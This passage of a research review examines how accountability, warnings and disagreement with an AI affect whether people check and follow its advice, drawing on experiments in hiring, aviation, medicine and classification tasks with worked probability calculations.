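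The lack of an effect from imposed accountability does not settle the question either. If a demand works only by making people feel accountable, then:

average effect of the demand = share of people it causes to feel accountable × effect of that feeling on them

Most airline pilots may well feel accountable already, since passengers' lives depend on their work. Students taking part for course credit have less reason to feel accountable until someone asks them to be. A demand for accountability might therefore change how only 20% of pilots feel. If feeling accountable raises checking by 25 points, the pilots' average checking would then rise by 0.20 × 25 = 5 points, which a small experiment would easily miss.

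### Responsibility and warnings in hiring

In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, the group that did not check more was told that the decision was theirs, that they were obliged to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Their instructions also cited European data protection law. These participants therefore faced a form of process accountability as well as a reminder of their responsibility.

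The instructions seem to have affected how participants felt. Asked to rate whether they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the law, the responsibility group averaged 3.5 out of 5, compared with 2.6 in the control group. Yet the responsibility group did not check significantly more, according to the software's logs. Some of its participants may have given the answer that the instructions suggested, since only their group had read about the law mentioned in the question.

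A third group read how the AI had assessed the applicants, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information. In the first of two hiring tasks, this group opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information about the applicants, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, it spent 32 seconds reading the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, and the control group spent 15.

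Both the responsibility group and the warned group read that they should verify the dashboard, but only the warned group read why it might be wrong. Skitka found a similar difference between students who had to verify the monitor and students who learned about the errors people make when using one. Under the checking rule, a warning can change how likely someone thinks the advice is to be wrong, but an order to check does not.

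The extra checking did not lead to better choices. In the first task, the warned group chose an average of 4.4 of the five suitable applicants and the control group chose 4.1, but the difference was not significant. In the second, the warned group chose 4.4 and the control group 4.5. Almost everyone did well, so there was little room to improve. Also, checking in the second task increased significantly only on the chatbot pages, where nobody could have found the mistakes the researchers had planted. The warned group still rated its own decisions higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.7 for the control group.

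The experiment is also too small to show that responsibility motivates people less than a warning. In the first task, the responsibility group opened about two more pages of detailed information than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 fewer to 8 more. The interval includes the warned group's increase of 7 pages.

### Working with an AI partner

León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021), in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, studied 40 people who managed resources with an AI agent. Half expected to justify their strategy. The article seems to report the same experiment as Wilkins's thesis, in which the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. This removed the usual expectation of being evaluated, so the two groups should have differed more in how accountable they felt than groups in most experiments do.

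The accountable participants took longer over their decisions and shared more resources with the AI. Their own scores fell and the AI's scores rose, but the combined score did not change significantly. Longer decisions may be a sign of more thought. If so, the participants were thinking about how to treat a partner, because there was no advice to accept or reject. People who expect to be interviewed about their strategy may also choose a generous strategy because it will be easy to defend.

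Participants also rated how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, and the two groups gave similar ratings. Wilkins had proposed this question as a measure of felt accountability, but it could easily be a poor one, because people who take an interview seriously may worry that they are unprepared, while people who expect no interview can easily imagine doing well. The thesis itself calls for a more reliable measure.

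Three of the eleven outcomes tested in the thesis differed significantly between the groups. If accountability had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. Three significant results are less likely to occur by chance, but these outcomes were the amount participants shared and each partner's score, so they may all reflect the same change in behaviour.

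### Which adviser is easier to defend

People who expect scrutiny may consider their audience when choosing an adviser. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value. Some needed the estimate to decide whether to sell, which in accounting is an operating decision, a choice about what to do. Others had to state the value on a business loan application, which is a reporting decision because it discloses a figure to outsiders. The researchers expected the loan application to put people under more pressure to justify their estimate.

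Participants saw photographs and recent sale prices, and estimated a property's value before and after receiving advice from an algorithm or a human estate agent. Some also saw the adviser's accuracy, which was high but not perfect. The researchers calculated the weight of advice.

People generally gave more weight to the advice when they saw the accuracy figure, but the increase was smaller for an algorithm's advice on the loan application. Without the figure, people relied on the algorithm more for the loan application than for deciding whether to sell.

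Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people under scrutiny examine the available information more critically, notice that even a highly accurate adviser makes mistakes, and are less forgiving of an algorithm's mistakes. But the weight of advice does not measure effort.

The greater reliance on the algorithm when no accuracy figure was shown fits a simpler explanation, that people under scrutiny want to look objective. In another experiment with the loan application, the researchers gave some people the goal of being objective and others the goal of being accurate. Those with the objectivity goal preferred the algorithm over the human more strongly.

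The two decisions differ in incentives as well as accountability. A loan applicant has a reason to want a high valuation, while someone deciding whether to sell needs a realistic one.

### Expecting a review of AI use

In a more recent experiment, people rejected good advice because they knew that someone would look at how often they had taken it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) tested whether people worry about how their use of AI looks to others even when nothing else depends on it. He recruited 220 people online to sort 50 blurred pictures into 16 categories. For each picture, they chose a category, then saw an AI's answer and could switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

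Everyone then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus, awarded if one randomly selected answer was correct. Half of the participants also expected the caller to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The review could not affect their pay, and they did not expect to have to explain themselves, as they would under full accountability.

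| | Without a review | Change when expecting a review |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 44.0% | −4.5 points |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 78.7% | −6.9 points |
| First answer correct | 46.8% | +0.5 points (not significant) |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | −2.7 points |
| Time on first answer | 14.5 seconds | +1.4 seconds (not significant) |
| Time deciding whether to switch | 6.7 seconds | −0.6 seconds (not significant) |

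People who expected a review accepted less advice, showed no sign of thinking harder and made worse decisions. They switched answers 4.5 points less often and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower, a loss of about 60 correct answers for every 100 switches they didn't make.

The review measured how often people followed the AI, not how well they told its right answers from its wrong ones, so they could lower their count without thinking. Almog described the review in neutral language, but participants may have assumed that heavy use of AI would look lazy. He cites a study by Ling and Imas in which people under-reported their use of AI to make a good impression. In his own experiment, 42 people who expected a review said they were uncomfortable about the call, compared with 27 who did not expect one.

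The experiment could not show whether a review makes people think harder on tasks where thinking helps, because Almog deliberately chose a task in which extra effort has little benefit. People who took longer over their first answer were slightly less accurate. The drop in AI use came mainly from non-white participants, whose use fell by 9.6 points more than white participants' did. This finding needs replication, because the analysis was exploratory and included only about 80 non-white participants.

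An audience can also encourage people to use AI. Almog cites research by Albright suggesting that when judges make visible mistakes, algorithmic recommendations protect their reputations. He also describes a study by Grimon and Mills of child protection workers deciding whether to send an investigator to a family. Managers encouraged the workers to consult an AI tool in team meetings, and working with it improved results. The managers' approval may have removed any stigma, but the workers had also been trained on what information they had that the algorithm lacked.

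### How far the experiments agree

| Experiment | What people had to expect | Sign that they felt it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick | Answering for overall performance or accuracy | Unclear | More checking and fewer errors |
| Mosier and colleagues | Accountability for simulated flights | Some pilots said they felt accountable | Nothing significant from the demand, but pilots who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors |
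| Shah and Bliss | Accountability for identifying targets | Unclear | The less reliable aid no longer led to more errors |
| León and colleagues | Justifying their strategy | No difference in how prepared they felt | Slower decisions, more sharing and lower scores for themselves |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Questions about their reasoning | Higher ratings of felt responsibility | No significant change in checking or accuracy |
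| Aghazadeh and colleagues | Outside scrutiny of a reported value | Unclear | Accuracy figures did less to increase reliance on the algorithm |
| Almog | A review of how often they followed the AI | More discomfort about the call | Less acceptance and lower accuracy, with no change in time |

The clearest improvements came when people had to answer for the quality of their work. When they expected someone to look at their strategy or their use of AI, they changed that instead, and their own performance got worse. This fits the research on audiences, but the pattern comes from only a few experiments, which also differ in their tasks, machines and participants.

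Several of the experiments were too small to detect modest effects. With two groups of n people each, a study has about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if the true difference, in standard deviations, is at least:

2.8 × √(2/n)

With 20 people in each group, León and colleagues could reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. For Kupfer and colleagues, with around 30 in each group, the threshold was about 0.7. They had planned to detect effects of 0.4, but a comparison between two groups of that size would find such an effect only about a third of the time. Almog's study, with 110 in each group, could reliably detect effects of about 0.4. In Skitka's first experiment, having the monitor increased omission errors by about 1.5 standard deviations, an effect that even a small study would almost certainly detect.

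Small samples also make positive results less trustworthy. A study that can detect only large effects is likely to overestimate any effect that reaches significance. This is a particular concern with Shah and Bliss's result, which depends on comparing the effect of the aid's reliability between two even smaller groups.

The evidence that accountability reduces errors comes mostly from cockpit and combat simulations, and much of it is more than 25 years old. The students in Skitka's experiment worked on a 486 personal computer with a monitoring aid that indicated which button to press. People's tendency to leave monitoring to a machine has probably not changed much since then, but none of the systems in these experiments was a language model, which can write a plausible justification for its own advice.

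## When the AI contradicts a person's own judgement

If an AI system rejects an applicant whom a recruiter was about to invite, she and the system can't both be right, so she has a reason to look at the application again, even if nobody will ever ask her about it. Disagreement might therefore make people check advice even when they feel neither responsible nor accountable. But they could also accept the system's advice or ignore it without much thought.

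### From conflict to reconsideration

A recruiter who sees the system's ranking first may never form a view that could conflict with it, so some interfaces ask for the user's answer before they show the advice. If she has only a faint impression of an applicant, she can still adopt the system's verdict without realising that she had been leaning the other way.

The person must also notice the conflict. The two-step experiments make this easy, but at work the evidence against a recommendation may be a certificate on the fourth page of a file, and she will find it only if she reads that far.

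Once a person notices that the AI's advice conflicts with her own judgement, she still has to recognise that one of them has made a mistake. This is easy when the question is whether an applicant has a driving licence, but when it is whether he would fit into the team, she may treat the conflict as a difference of taste and carry on.

She can then re-examine the application, defer to the system or dismiss its advice. Deferring and dismissing both settle the matter at once, so she will be tempted to do one or the other if she is short of time, can't get at the evidence or doesn't know how to judge it. She will assume that the mistake is hers if she thinks the system is almost never wrong, and that it is the system's if she has a low opinion of it.

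People may also tire of dealing with advice that conflicts with their own judgement. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only sometimes. People who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted less and less advice over time, although all of it was appropriate. The decline was smaller when the AI sometimes withheld advice. The researchers attribute this pattern to the burden of repeatedly reconciling the AI's view with one's own.

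### How disagreement changes the case for checking

An invented example shows how much a conflict could matter under the checking rule. Suppose that the system is right about 90% of applicants and the recruiter, working alone, is right about 86% (six out of seven). Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently and that every applicant is either suitable or unsuitable. When they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. With a as the system's accuracy and h as hers, the chance that it is the system is:

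chance that the advice is wrong, given disagreement = (1 − a)·h / [(1 − a)·h + a·(1 − h)]

The probability that the advice is wrong is therefore 0.086/(0.086 + 0.129), or 0.40, up from 0.10 before she knew of the conflict. If a check would again correct half of the wrong advice and spoil 2% of the right advice, the gain in accuracy from checking rises from 0.032 to 0.40 × 0.5 − 0.60 × 0.02 = 0.188. If the effort of checking counts as 1 on the same scale as the stake, the stake at which checking becomes worthwhile falls from about 31 to about 5.

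The effect depends on how good her own judgement is:

| Her accuracy alone | Chance that the advice is wrong if they disagree | Stake needed | Chance that the advice is wrong if they agree | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 31 | 10% | 31 |
| 70% | 21% | 11 | 4.5% | 275 |
| 86% | 40% | 5 | 1.8% | none is large enough |

A recruiter whose own judgement is right only half the time learns nothing from disagreeing with the AI, because she would disagree with good and bad advice equally often. Beginners are probably the people who most need warnings about bad advice, but their own disagreement with the AI is a poor sign that the advice is wrong.

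The recruiter in the bottom row would be right in 60% of conflicts if she always deferred, 40% if she always dismissed the advice and 79% if she checked. Checking therefore helps her most if she would otherwise stick to her first view. But if she wrongly believes she is 99% accurate, she will put the chance that the system is wrong at 92% and see little point in checking the file.

### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

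In 1992, Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave pilots a simulated engine fire. Some pilots used an automated checklist that wrongly included an instruction to shut down the other engine, and 75% of them did so despite contrary readings in the cockpit. Only 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The pilots who followed the automated checklist may not have looked at the readings, or they may have looked and believed the computer anyway. The same is true of the students in Skitka's flight simulation, who followed wrong instructions even though accurate gauges were on the same screen.

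Skitka tried to settle the question by making the conflict obvious. Seventy students imagined flying a plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. They read that the flight computer indicated a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. They then chose which engine to shut down in 18 scenarios, which varied in how far away the nearest airport was (close or far) and how often the computer and the gauges were each right (50%, 80% or a higher percentage of the time, which Skitka's report gives as both 90% and 99%).

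The students followed the computer in about half of their choices, but they should have favoured it if people discount other information when a computer contradicts it. They mostly chose whichever source was more reliable, so they were not choosing at random. When the two were equally reliable, they had no significant preference.

In two further studies, 69 students imagined driving home in a car whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating, and another 61 imagined supervising a nuclear power plant whose computer and gauges disagreed about the temperature of the reactor core. Both groups again followed the computer about half the time on average. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mostly because they act before looking at other information. She found this encouraging because it is easier for designers to make a gauge more visible than to change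 how people weigh it.

The averages in the airplane study combine students who behaved differently. Many followed the computer in about a third of their choices, and many others did so in about two thirds. The students also knew exactly how reliable each source was and had nothing else to do, which made the conflict much easier to resolve than it would be in a cockpit. A recruiter may notice that a reference contradicts the system's assessment and have no idea which is more often right.

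Students in the car and nuclear studies also showed a bias towards warnings. When one source warned of a problem and the other indicated that all was well, they tended to follow the warning, even if it came from the less reliable source. They sided with the reactor's computer in 68% of choices when it recommended an emergency shutdown, and with the gauges in 69% when those indicated the need for one. The bias was stronger if failing to shut down an overheating reactor could release radioactivity. In the car study, it appeared when students could stop in a safe neighbourhood but not when they would have had to stop in a dangerous one.

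In the earlier simulations, the machine usually recommended doing something when the gauges indicated that nothing needed to be done. Some of the commission errors may therefore have occurred because people preferred action to inaction, rather than because they preferred the computer's advice to the gauges.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, name the two possibilities that Skitka tried to separate. In *weak automation bias*, a person follows the machine's advice without consulting readily available evidence against it. In *strong automation bias*, the person knows about that evidence and follows the advice anyway. The recruiter shows the weak form if she rejects an applicant without opening the file that contains the applicant's certificate, and the strong form if she has read the certificate but still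 rejects the applicant because the system classified the applicant as unqualified.

Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and connect it with the habit of saving effort. They consider the strong form more troubling because the person has handed over their judgement to the machine. They connect the strong form with *overtrust*, which means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants.

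Making a conflict more visible could help people who would otherwise have overlooked it, but someone who shows the strong form has already seen it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research from Skitka's group that supports this. When contrary information was easy to see, people who believed computers were better decision-makers were much more likely to follow wrong recommendations. When people had to look for the information, that belief was only weakly related to their errors.

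The scenario studies suggest that the strong form is uncommon when people know how reliable each source is, but they don't show that the same is true when people have to guess. Someone who defers to the system after seeing a conflict isn't necessarily biased, because following the system is sensible when the only contrary evidence is their own hunch and the system has a much better record.

### Changing one's mind, and taking longer

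Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested how people respond when an AI contradicts them about a medical diagnosis. Their 81 participants, most of them under 35, each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each, they chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation with a brief explanation, and chose and rated again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that the AI contradicted each person's first choice in four cases and confirmed it in the other four.

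| | AI contradicted the first choice | AI confirmed the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the diagnosis | 45.7% | 1.2% |
| Average change in confidence | −0.09 | +0.96 |
| Average time for the final choice | 6.0 seconds | 2.7 seconds |

The recommendation came in either a human-like or a machine-like voice, but this made no significant difference to any of the results.

The small average drop in confidence after a contradiction combines two reactions. People who kept their diagnosis became less confident by 0.36 points, while those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. The researchers see a confirmation bias, because agreement raised confidence much more than disagreement lowered it. This is plausible, but the comparison is not quite fair, because people the AI had persuaded could switch to its diagnosis. Those who kept their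 own were the ones it had persuaded least, so their confidence would have fallen only a little even if they had weighed the advice without bias.

The longer times are also hard to interpret. People may have spent the extra 3.3 seconds thinking about the symptoms again, but probably from memory, because they returned only to the screens for choosing a diagnosis and rating their confidence, not to the description of the patient. They may instead have been wondering whether to trust the AI, getting over their surprise or finding another button. Some may have been distracted, since they took part online without supervision.

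Even when people think deliberately, they may not be scrutinizing the advice. Suppose that two recruiters each take 20 seconds longer whenever the system contradicts them, and that the system is right in half of these conflicts. One recruiter accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones. The other accepts half of each. Both change their minds equally often, but only the first can tell good advice from bad. A researcher can't distinguish them without knowing which recommendations were right. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so their study can't show whether contradiction improved anyone's decisions.

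Having more time seems to help some people resist bad advice. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people disagreed with an AI's wrong predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide instead of 10. The experiment controlled how much time people had, whereas a person who chooses to take longer may just have found the case harder.

### How far people move towards the advice

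In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people in the United States to judge from photographs whether 160 people, whose ages the researchers knew, were over 21. (The DGP, or data-generating process, is here the unknown way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) For each face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21, saw the AI's message "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could then revise their answer. More accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of a $6 bonus.

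People who had been almost certain moved furthest when the AI contradicted them. Those who first put the probability of "Over 21" at 10% or less moved from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% after reading "More likely Over 21". Those who began at 90% or more fell from 97.6% to 77.6% after the opposite message. People who had leaned only slightly against the AI's verdict moved by about eight percentage points.

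This is not what one would expect from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It works with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the message = odds before × (chance of the message if the person is over 21 / chance of the message if under 21)

The AI gave the message "More likely Over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were under, so the message should multiply the odds that someone is over 21 by 0.83/0.30, or about 2.8. A participant who starts at a 2.5% chance should then move only to 6.6%, while one who starts at 45% should move to 69%. Participants did roughly the reverse, changing extreme beliefs a lot and moderate ones only a little. Half of them knew the AI's accuracy figures, but they revised their beliefs in much the same way as the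 others.

The calculation takes people's first answers at face value. Only 62% of them were on the right side of 50%, so participants who felt certain may have been right to doubt themselves once the AI disagreed. If so, they did take the disagreement as a sign that someone was wrong, and considered that it might be them.

Participants don't seem to have looked at the faces for much longer, though. The median participant gave the first answer after four seconds and the second after seven, including the time to read and close the message. Most of the large moves also didn't change the verdict. Someone who goes from 2.5% to 31.8% still thinks the person is probably under 21, while a move from 45% to 53% reverses the verdict. Overall, 66.2% of the final answers were on the right side of 50%, up from 61.8%. The AI was right about 76.3% of the faces, so participants would have done even better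 by deferring every time.

### Trust after a conflict

Disagreement can also change what people think of the AI. Yang (2026), in *When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment*, ran four experiments with a total of 859 physical education teachers, coaches and advanced students. Participants read about situations such as a possible sports injury, gave their own judgement, received an AI recommendation that agreed or conflicted with it, and judged again.

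In the first experiment, which had 168 participants, those whose own judgement conflicted with the AI's advice trusted the AI less afterwards than those whose judgement agreed with it. Their trust averaged 4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.42, a large difference of about one standard deviation. They also gave the advice less weight, 0.48 compared with 0.62.

The two weights are hard to compare because when the AI agrees with someone, their first answer is so close to the advice that even a trivial adjustment can produce a high weight. In the conflict group, Yang aimed for a gap of about two points on the rating scale, so a weight of 0.48 means a move of about one point. That may well be further than anyone in the agreement group moved.

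In the last experiment, some of the 243 participants also received the AI's reasons. Average trust was 0.81 points lower after a conflict than after agreement when participants saw no reasons, and 0.18 points lower when they did. Reasons might help people check the advice, because people can compare the reasons with what they know about the athlete. They might also just make the AI sound convincing.

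The situations had no correct answers, so the experiments can't show whether participants were right to lose trust or to keep it. Yang did not preregister the experiments, and the surviving records don't show how participants ended up in each group. The results are better evidence that disagreement lowers trust than that it leads people to reconsider the case.

### Physicians who adapted poor advice

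The most realistic of the recent experiments asked doctors how they would treat sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Physicians must decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians in the United States four to six difficult cases each, based on real patients. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatments that a panel of five experts had already rated.

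The researchers assigned each physician to one of three kinds of AI advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without advice. The advice was often poor because the researchers had chosen the kind of complex cases on which their system did badly.

| Advice | Physicians who chose a best-rated treatment | Expected result of always following the advice |
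|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. They also did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid. Their advantage over physicians without advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

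Physicians who saw the AI's advice chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% for physicians who had not seen it. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But when it was poor, physicians who saw it often chose a treatment one step away from the recommended one, such as the same amount of fluid with an additional drug. These neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be among the best than treatments further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think the physicians reconsidered the case when the AI contradicted them and then adapted its plan.

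Some of their comments support this. Of the 158 physicians who wrote comments, seven said that the AI made them think harder about the patient or re-evaluate the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. Physicians with a single recommendation were also more likely to report, when asked after each case, that the AI had made them second-guess their plan. Some physicians who received options to consider, however, found the conflicting suggestions frustrating. Four concluded from the AI's output that there was no right answer, which would give them less reason to look for one.

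However, seven out of 158 is only 4%, and people don't always know what influenced them. A simpler explanation for the pattern of choices is that everyone who saw a recommendation just moved one step towards it. Physicians without advice more often chose treatments close to the AI's recommendation when it was good than when it was poor. One step would therefore take many physicians to the recommended treatment when the advice was good, but only to a treatment next to it when the advice was poor. They would seem to be adapting poor advice selectively, even though they had responded to all advice in the same way. The study can't rule this out because it compares decisions made with and without advice, not each physician's opinion before and after seeing it.

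### What agreement does to checking

People have less reason to check the system's advice when it agrees with their own judgement. In the invented example, the chance that the system is wrong falls from 10% to 1.8% when it agrees with the more accurate recruiter. At that level her checks would do more harm than good, so she is right not to check.

This reasoning fails if she and the system tend to make the same mistakes. In an earlier example, a recruiter was wrong about 30 of 100 applicants and an AI was wrong about 20. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong about the same six applicants. They were both wrong about the same ten, so the AI was wrong in 14% of the cases where they agreed. A recruiter who looks again only when the system contradicts her will miss all ten. Shared mistakes are likely if a well-written but dishonest application fools both of them, or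 if the system learned from past decisions by recruiters like her.

An AI's agreement can also make people more confident in a mistake. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe an earlier study in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. When an AI's figure matched a pathologist's own flawed estimate, it reinforced the error, which the researchers called *false confirmation*. Surprisingly, time pressure weakened the effect. In the self-diagnosis experiment, people became almost a point more confident after the AI agreed with them, and changed their answer in only four of 324 cases. The AI agreed with whatever they had chosen, so its agreement contained no information about the patient.

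In the experiment with faces, by contrast, agreement barely affected people who were already fairly sure. Those who began at 90% confidence or higher moved by less than one percentage point when the AI agreed. They had little room to move, but the researchers estimate that people hardly moved from any starting point above 62%. Under Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 70% should rise to 87%. These participants seem to have taken agreement to mean that they could leave their answer alone. Agreement did not make them overconfident, but they had no more reason to look at the face again than the people who thought they had diagnosed a patient correctly.

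### Disagreement when nobody is asking

Under the checking rule, disagreement raises the chance that the advice is wrong, while felt responsibility and accountability raise the stake. A higher chance of error could partly make up for a lower stake, and the reverse. In an earlier illustration, a recruiter who felt that the system shared the blame had a stake of only 20, below the threshold of 31, and skipped the check. If the system contradicts her and the threshold falls to 5, she will check.

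On these invented numbers, disagreement changes whether recruiters check only if they care somewhat, with stakes between about 5 and 31. A recruiter with a stake of 40 would have checked anyway, and one with a stake of 3 won't check even after a conflict. Disagreement would do little to make someone check if they feel no responsibility and expect no questions. They would still have to settle the conflict, but would do so in the easiest way.

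Accountability could also make disagreement less useful by encouraging defensive bolstering, in which people put effort into justifying a position they have already taken instead of finding out whether it is right. For example, a recruiter who has already told her manager whom she wants to invite may respond to a conflicting AI recommendation by thinking of arguments against it.

None of the experiments described here randomly varied both accountability and disagreement. The people who judged faces and diagnoses were barely accountable for their answers, yet many changed them when the AI disagreed. People can therefore react to a conflict even when accountability is low, though these participants may have deferred to the AI without checking anything. Almog's experiment comes closer, because people who expected a review of their AI use switched answers less often when the AI disagreed with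 them. But a review of AI use gives people a reason to keep their first answer, whereas a manager who asks how they resolved the conflict would give them a reason to examine it.

The two influences may also be hard to separate. One physician in the sepsis experiment spent more time thinking about the patient because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision." The AI's advice seems to have put some of the same pressure on this physician as an audience would. None of the other 157 physicians who commented is known to have described the advice that way, and the experiment did not measure how accountable they felt.

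## Choosing between advisers who disagree

A recruiter who doubts an AI system's assessment of an applicant can ask a colleague or a second system. If the two advisers disagree, she has to judge how accurate each is and how much to trust her own view. She also has to judge how independent they are, because systems trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

### Why agreement can mean little

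Suppose two systems each judge the same 100 applicants and each get 80 right. The table compares a pair whose mistakes are independent with a pair that share 18 mistakes and each make two that the other doesn't.

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 78 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Disagree | 32 | 4 |
| Chance that a shared verdict is right | 94% | 81% |

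Agreement between the independent systems is strong evidence. When the other two agree, the recruiter learns barely more than from one of them alone, but they agree far more often, so the recruiter may find the less informative pair more reassuring.

When the systems disagree, she can break the tie with her own judgement. Suppose she is right 70% of the time and her mistakes are independent of theirs. If she follows the systems whenever they agree, she will be right about 64 + 0.7 × 32 = 86 applicants with the independent pair, and 78 + 0.7 × 4 = 81 with the other pair. She would get 80 right by following either system alone.

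### A second opinion beside the AI's

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested whether a second opinion helps people use AI advice better. In their first experiment, 428 online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. They saw each review alongside the answer of an AI text classifier that was right about 15 of them. Three of the four groups also saw the answer of another worker who had judged the review without the AI. These second opinions matched the AI's answers on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews, depending on the group.

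Participants followed the AI less when the other worker disagreed with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant with no second opinion followed the AI 87% of the time when it was right and 79% when it was wrong. When a worker from the high-agreement group contradicted the AI, these estimates fell to 67% and 55%. Participants did not follow the AI more when the other worker agreed with it.

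Accuracy did not change significantly in any group. In the high-agreement group, overreliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6.1. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the net effect on accuracy was:

0.25 × 12.0 − 0.75 × 6.1 = −1.6 points

If second opinions changed reliance by the same amounts with other AI systems, they would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time.

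Participants took longer to decide when the second opinions came from workers who agreed with the AI on half of the reviews or fewer. The extra time is weak evidence of careful thought, because the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. That is less than nine seconds per review, and each review had 280 to 300 words, so most people can hardly have read them. Lu and colleagues suggest that participants used agreement as a rough sign of how good the AI was, without working out who was right about each review.

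Agreement with the AI was a poor guide to whether to rely on it, as one can calculate from the published agreement rates. The workers who agreed least with the AI judged only 42% of the reviews correctly. When they disagreed with it, the AI was wrong 26% of the time, almost the same as its overall error rate of 25%. Their disagreement therefore hardly helped to identify the AI's errors, yet participants in this group relied on the AI least. The high-agreement workers judged 72% of the reviews correctly, and when they disagreed with the AI, it was wrong 43% of the time.

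In a second experiment with 516 people, attributing the second opinions to a person rather than to another AI made no significant difference. Two of the four groups with second opinions were significantly less accurate than the group without them.

The third experiment, with 336 people, gave second opinions only on request. Just over a third of those who could ask ever did. The 31 who asked for opinions from high-agreement workers followed the AI on 47% of the reviews it got wrong, compared with 61% for similar people who could not ask. Their underreliance did not rise significantly, and their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers matched the two groups on characteristics such as age and education, but people who ask for a second opinion may also be more careful.

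### Panels of AIs

Tsuchiya and Baba gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AIs. Besides predicting incomes, some participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again.

Three AIs helped a little more than one on two tasks. Average accuracy on incomes was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on dating was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size had no significant effect on predictions about reoffending. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

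The next table shows what people with three AIs did when the majority contradicted their first answer.

| Task | Corrected a wrong answer: AIs unanimous | Corrected a wrong answer: AIs split | Kept a right answer: AIs unanimous | Kept a right answer: AIs split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

A dissenting AI made people less likely to follow a wrong majority, but also less likely to follow good advice. When one of five AIs dissented, people still became more accurate after seeing the advice. When the panel split three to two, their accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and they became less confident in their judgments about incomes and reoffending.

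The advisers themselves may partly explain why larger panels did not help more. Each AI was right 70% of the time. If three such AIs made independent mistakes, their majority would be right this often:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With five AIs, the figure would be 84%. But these AIs were simple decision models trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

Tsuchiya and Baba also asked participants whether responsibility for the outcome lay with the AI. Average ratings ranged from 1.0 to 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, with no significant difference between panel sizes. If responsibility diffuses among advisers as it does in human groups, one might expect larger panels to be assigned more of it. These ratings did not measure how responsible participants themselves felt.

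Conflicting AI advice did less harm to people who knew the subject well. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) observed 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams at two tournaments. Each team chose two AI teammates for each round. On one type of question, the team agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer for points.

The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, compared with 59% for a randomly chosen AI teammate and 82% for the teams' final answers. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to follow would have reached 78%, so the teams added knowledge of their own.

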